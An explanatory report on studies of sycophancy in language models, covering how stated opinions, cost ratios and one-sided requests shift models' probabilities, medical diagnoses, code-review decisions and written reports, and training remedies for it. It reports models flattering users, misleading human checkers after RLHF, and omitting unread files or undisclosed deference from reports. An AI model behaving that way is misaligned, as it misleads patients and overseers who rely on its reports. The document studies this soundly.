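Evaluators can give a language model the same case file hundreds of times and change only the description of the overseer. This lets them measure directly whether the model shifts its report toward what the overseer expects or wants. Nobody could have tested Petrov this way, by showing him the same alarm again with a calmer superior on duty.

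### One case file, four prompts

The evaluator asks for a probability and a recommendation under four conditions. Suppose a model puts a patient's cancer risk at 5% when it knows nothing about the overseer. The table shows how the model should respond when the evaluator adds a line to the file.

| Added to the file | Probability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | Depends on the cost ratio the model assumes |
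| "I'm fairly sure this is cancer." | 5%, unless the overseer knows something the file omits | Unchanged if the probability is |
| "Missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy." | 5% | Biopsy, because the threshold is 2% |
| A second scan with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 34% | Biopsy at any cost ratio above about 2 to 1 |

Only the second scan should clearly change the probability. The evaluator needs this condition because a model that ignored everything its overseer wrote would do well on the others. The evaluator should also run each prompt several times, since a model's answers vary by chance. Some overseers should lean toward "no cancer," so the evaluator can tell a model that follows its overseer from one that always leans toward caution.

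Researchers have so far tested these conditions mostly in separate studies, with different models and cases.

### When the overseer's opinion is evidence

An overseer's opinion should change the model's probability if it reflects something the file leaves out. Suppose a doctor who has examined the patient says "cancer" for 60% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. The opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a model that estimated 5% from the file should move to 14%. A doctor who fears lawsuits might say "cancer" for 90% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so the model should stay below 6%.

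A shift toward the overseer therefore doesn't prove sycophancy. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) isolated sycophancy by changing who held the opinion. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end, then told them that either a named outsider or the user expected a certain outcome. If a model moved further for the user than for the outsider, they counted the difference as sycophancy. The table shows some of the shifts in log odds.

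| Model | Shift toward an outsider's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

A shift of 0.32 turns 50% into 58%, and a shift of 1.16 turns it into 76%. GPT-4o mini shifted toward almost anyone's opinion, while the small Llama model shifted only toward the user's. The comparison doesn't show that shifting toward the outsider was reasonable, because the prompt gave no reason to think the outsider knew anything. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one opinion may also have hinted at the user's own view.

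Their second measure uses Bayes's rule to check whether each model's estimates are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 20% chance, and considers a new fact 60% likely if the outcome will happen and 30% likely if it won't. Learning the fact should raise its estimate to 33%. If the model reports 25% without knowing the user's view but 32% when the user expects the outcome, it has become more accurate by being sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in models that reacted too weakly to evidence, so an evaluator who checks only whether answers improve would miss the sycophancy.

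Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models follow users to please them. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

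The researchers also told some models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the answers about as much as before. This suggests that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience in the moment. Training could still be the cause, because a model that learned to agree when agreement was rewarded might keep agreeing even when the user won't see the answer.

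A model can also score low on sycophancy because it resists suggestions from any source. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks far better if the evaluator tests only suggestions from users, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including many that would have corrected its mistakes.

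### How training taught models to agree

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all of them. They also examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, as models of rewarded agreement predict. Sycophancy was still strong in a 2025 study cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average.

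Training on human approval can also make mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people check, under time pressure, answers that a model gave before and after such training. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

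The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Its tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy.

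### How far recent models follow a stated lean

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how much a model's expressed belief shifts with the user's. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim and screening out prompts that contained new evidence. Other language models then estimated the probability that the user gave the claim in each prompt and that the model gave it in each answer. The score is the slope of the model's log odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the model's log odds shift about a fifth as much as the user's.

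They scored ordinary questions separately from instructions, such as a request to write a report that takes the claim for granted. They included only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered. The last two columns below, which are not from the study, apply the scores to a model that would report 5% to a neutral user but is answering a user who seems 90% sure.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction | 5% becomes, in conversation | 5% becomes, under instruction |
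|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 5.1% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 6% | 7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 7% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 9% | 20% |

None of these models would cross the public's 10% threshold in conversation, but two would clearly cross it when following an instruction. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested moved further under instruction than in conversation. An overseer who asks "How likely is cancer?" may therefore get a more honest answer than one who says "Write up the case for a biopsy."

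The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. One of the two judging models gave instruction scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. The claims also concerned general questions, such as whether social media harms teenagers, and a model may behave differently when reporting on an individual patient.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models each read 1,391 medical cases and listed their five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when it was a plausible alternative. For plausible alternatives, the rate was 11% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the two best performers.

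These rates understate how unstable the answers were. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of conversations, usually to one the patient hadn't suggested. A patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. An overseer who keeps asking "Are you sure?" may therefore change a model's answer without steering it toward any particular diagnosis.

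Specialized training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, changed its diagnosis in 48% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, compared with 79% for Gemma 3. It also accepted an invented disease 26% of the time, down from 50%. Some of the changes to a plausible alternative may have been harmless, because two diagnoses can be almost equally likely, but accepting an invented disease is never harmless.

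Models that are accurate when asked a neutral question can still shift their estimates toward the result a user wants. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data in which hospital mergers raised prices. In a neutral prompt, the user asked the models to determine the effect. In others, the user wrote "I want to show" that prices rose, or that they did not. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often reduced their estimates most when the user wanted to show no increase.

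Part of this pattern could be an artifact, because if a model finds no effect with the neutral prompt, its estimate has little room to shrink. "I want to show" is also partly an instruction about what to write, but an analyst who followed it honestly would present the data favorably without changing the estimate.

### What happens when the overseer states a cost ratio

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. In some of these queries, they also stated how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. They then calculated which ratio best explained each model's recommendations, given its own probabilities.

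Most capable models moved their recommendations in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, while the Claude models moved less than the ratios required, especially at the extremes. Without a stated ratio, models behaved as if they had chosen one, and the implied ratio varied with the model and with how long it reasoned. A hospital that asks for a recommendation without stating a ratio therefore gets one based on a ratio that its staff didn't choose.

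The study used cases from an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and it did not make more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally add some, so the way the service weighed the two errors was probably not its only weakness. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues could not reproduce the service exactly.

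Their study cannot show whether telling a model how much worse one error is than the other distorts its probabilities, because they asked for probabilities in a separate query that never mentioned this. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. Four AI reviewers estimated the chance that a proposed code change, or patch, would fail its tests, and then approved or rejected it. One version of the prompt treated the two kinds of error as equally bad. Another treated approving a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and stated the resulting threshold for rejection, about a 9% chance of failure.

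The reported probabilities differed between the two prompts by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points. Much of this was noise, since it was only 2 to 7 points more than the difference between repeated calls with the same prompt. For DeepSeek, one of the four reviewers, the extra difference could also be due to chance.

In a smaller set of carefully matched cases, three of the four reviewers reported an average risk 7 to 10 points lower when a miss was more serious. The fourth reviewer's average hardly changed. The drop is surprising because a system trying to please a fearful overseer would report a higher risk. One reviewer often copied the threshold from the prompt as its probability, doing so 37 times out of 80 when a second AI had raised no warning. The experiment cannot distinguish such copying from other explanations, such as choosing an action first and then a number to fit it.

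The change in probabilities led to worse decisions. The table shows the average loss for each pair of patches, one good and one bad, when accepting the bad patch counts as a loss of 10 and rejecting the good one counts as a loss of 1. Rejecting both would give a loss of 1.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions | Threshold applied to probabilities from the 10-to-1 prompt | Threshold applied to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
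|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

The last two columns use the same threshold on the same patches, so the difference between them comes from the reviewers' probabilities. The reviewers approved more bad patches when they were told how bad a miss would be. GPT-5.5 did worst here, although it gave the most accurate probabilities when the prompt didn't say how bad any error would be.

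The reviewers also had trouble adjusting their answers to new evidence. In one test, each saw a warning or an all-clear from a second system and was told how accurate that system was. If the system is right 80% of the time, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 4. In 11 of 12 comparisons, doing this multiplication in code gave more accurate probabilities than leaving it to the reviewer.

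### Whether the stated probabilities are usable

A model can resist its overseer's lean and still report poor probabilities. In the triage study, the models gave a random clear emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time, but most of them were poorly calibrated. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest that a hospital use a sample of reviewed cases to find the cutoff that gives the best results at its chosen cost ratio. This can fix the hospital's own decisions, but the probabilities would still mislead a reader with a different ratio.

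The probabilities may also be reliable on one task and not on another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on exam questions and diagnostic cases. A frontier model was correct every time it gave an answer a probability of at least 90%. It did so for almost all of the exam questions but only 44% of the 52 diagnostic cases, or about 23. A model that was right 90% of the time would get 23 such answers right in a row about one time in eleven. Smaller, locally run models gave probabilities that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

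An overseer who fears missing a dangerous disease also needs the model's probability for that disease, not just its confidence in the leading diagnosis. A model might be 90% sure that a patient has a harmless condition, but if most of the remaining 10% is for a dangerous disease, the patient may need another test.

### What a report leaves out

A report can mislead without containing a false number. Suppose a model scans a program that has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a scan of all the files would find such a flaw 90% of the time. If a full scan finds nothing, the risk falls to 1.1%. If the model can open only half the files and finds nothing, the risk is still 5.8%. If it then reports "no flaws found" without mentioning the unread files, an overseer who approves programs only when the risk is below 2% will approve one they would otherwise have held back.

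Training on raters' preferences could reward a model for not mentioning files it didn't read, whether it left them out to please someone or because it judged them unimportant. As with the hidden error messages described earlier, raters who never learn about the omission will probably prefer the report that sounds complete.

Models also tend not to disclose an overseer's influence on their answers. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), only 1.5% of models' explanations mentioned relying on the user's suggestion. Showing readers the model's confidence seemed to help them discount explanations that followed a wrong suggestion. The models were older, but an inspector who reads only a model's explanation could still miss that the model had followed the overseer.

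In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested how a one-sided request affects what a model writes about a study's results. They gave a model four sets of statistics, each with four different instructions, and collected 30 reports for every combination. Another model compared the reports with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often a report's factual conclusion was wrong.

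| Correct interpretation | Neutral request | "Completely honest" request | Request to look only for weaknesses | Request to look for any positive sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

A model that obeys a request to look only for weaknesses will write a negative report, but it errs when it concludes that a well-supported effect is doubtful. The bottom-right result is stranger because the model usually didn't claim the positive finding that the user wanted. Instead, it changed its conclusion from "the study is inconclusive" to "the study shows no effect," which also overstates the evidence.

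Tone changed much more often than factual conclusions did. When asked to look only for weaknesses, the model wrote in a more negative tone than the results justified in 83 to 100% of its reports, even when its conclusion was correct. That tone could push a worried overseer across the action threshold. An explicit probability would at least give the overseer something to compare with the tone.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

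The most direct remedy is to change what training rewards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a probability *q* that the answer was correct. Let *C* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

*C* − (*q* − *C*)².

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is the squared-error penalty, a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

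A logarithmic penalty would not work here, even though it is a proper scoring rule. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions.

Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, the new reward cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

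Damani and colleagues did not test unequal error costs. An honest probability doesn't depend on those costs, but their reward only slightly penalizes understating a rare danger. Reporting 1% when the true risk is 5% adds only 0.0016 to the expected penalty, even though it puts the reported risk below an overseer's threshold of 2%. A developer who cares about such cases could use a scoring rule that gives more weight to errors at low probabilities.

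In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues reward a model for helping its readers make good forecasts. The model writes a few paragraphs that include statements of confidence. A simulated reader uses the text to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question, and the model's reward depends on how well those probabilities match the correct answer. Suppose the true risk of cancer is 5%. If the model writes "probably harmless" and the reader guesses 30%, the expected score on a logarithmic rule is −0.40. If it writes "about a 5% chance of cancer" and the reader guesses 6%, the score rises to −0.20, so the model learns to be more specific.

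Band and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters this way. Readers of its text made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of text from versions trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy. The study also did not test cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. If the simulated reader treated every risk as three times as high as reported, the reward would train the model to report 1.7% when its estimate was 5%. The reader's forecasts would improve, but the model would be understating the risk without disclosing it.

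Later training can undo these gains. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines what happens when developers train an accurate model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It measures the damage by the loss from wrong decisions. If the reported risk and the true risk *p* fall on opposite sides of the action threshold *t*, the loss is |*p* − *t*|. Otherwise, it is zero. With a threshold of 10%, reporting 12% for a true risk of 5% gives a loss of 0.05, but reporting 70% for a true risk of 30% gives no loss because both are above the threshold.

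### Keeping the lean and the costs out of the prompt

Developers can also withhold information that shouldn't affect the probability. Kudum and colleagues tested this with unequal error costs. Their reviewers estimated the risk of failure from a prompt that mentioned no costs, threshold or decision. Ordinary code then adjusted the estimate to match past outcomes, combined it with a second model's score and applied the threshold.

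When the two errors carried the same penalty, this system approved 58 to 68% of the patches, and its average penalty per pair was 0.07 lower than with the reviewer's adjusted score alone. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it rejected every patch, for a penalty of 1. This was better than the reviewers' own decisions, which had penalties between 1.4 and 3.7, but no better than having no reviewer. Keeping the penalties out of the prompt prevented harmful approvals, but the probabilities didn't separate good patches from bad well enough to justify any approvals at that ratio.

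The same approach could hide an overseer's opinion from the model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a model retrieves the relevant fact several processing steps after information about a stated opinion reaches the point where the model forms its answer. The opinion influences what the model retrieves. This suggests that removing the opinion may work better than telling the model to ignore it, though the study did not compare the two.

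Removing the overseer's opinion is harder than removing a cost ratio because the opinion can be mixed with evidence the model needs. A doctor's note might say, "The lump is hard and doesn't move, and I'm sure it's cancer." A hospital could have doctors enter observations and opinions in separate fields, but a request to "rule out cancer" can still reveal what the doctor fears. Hiding one doctor's lean also doesn't remove a lean that the raters shared, as explained earlier. None of these studies tested hiding an overseer's opinion when one error was worse than the other.

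### Training for the same answer in every framing

A developer can train a model to keep its probability steady when it sees the costs, instead of hiding them from it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using six small models, cost ratios from 1:10 to 10:1, and 200 cases from areas such as medicine, finance and education. They first asked each model for a probability five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then presented the same case as a decision, such as buying insurance or placing a bet, worded in eight ways.

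Before training, the models' probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points when costs appeared, after an adjustment for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated. The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the action that followed from it. The shift fell to between 2 and 12 points. It stayed low for new wordings but was two to three times as large in new subject areas as in familiar ones.

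The decisions improved too, but less reliably. When the wording described a kind of payoff the model hadn't seen in training, 16 to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Models that wrote out the calculation usually did better. A hospital can avoid this problem by having ordinary code apply the threshold.

The researchers also trained models to notice when a prompt didn't state both costs. In that case the model should give a probability, say which cost is missing and make no recommendation, so that it doesn't silently choose a cost ratio for the overseer. When asked for a short answer, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43% of cases before training and 85 to 99.7% after.

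The training makes a model consistent but not accurate. A model that reports 20% whenever the true risk is 5%, whatever the costs, would still count as consistent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also varied only the costs and the wording, not the overseer's opinion. A developer could try the same method for opinions by training the model toward the answer it gives when the prompt describes no overseer.

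Atwell and colleagues tried something similar, without unequal error costs, by training the smallest Llama model on answers consistent with Bayes's rule. The model's extra shift toward the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, largely because its shift toward an outsider's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, reduced the extra shift to 0.41 and raised the shift toward outsiders to 0.29.

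Simpler remedies can make a model too resistant to outside input. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models then followed both the user and reliable sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). In open-weight models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy had a similar side effect. An evaluator who checks a retrained model only for agreement with the overseer could therefore approve one that also ignores the second scan.
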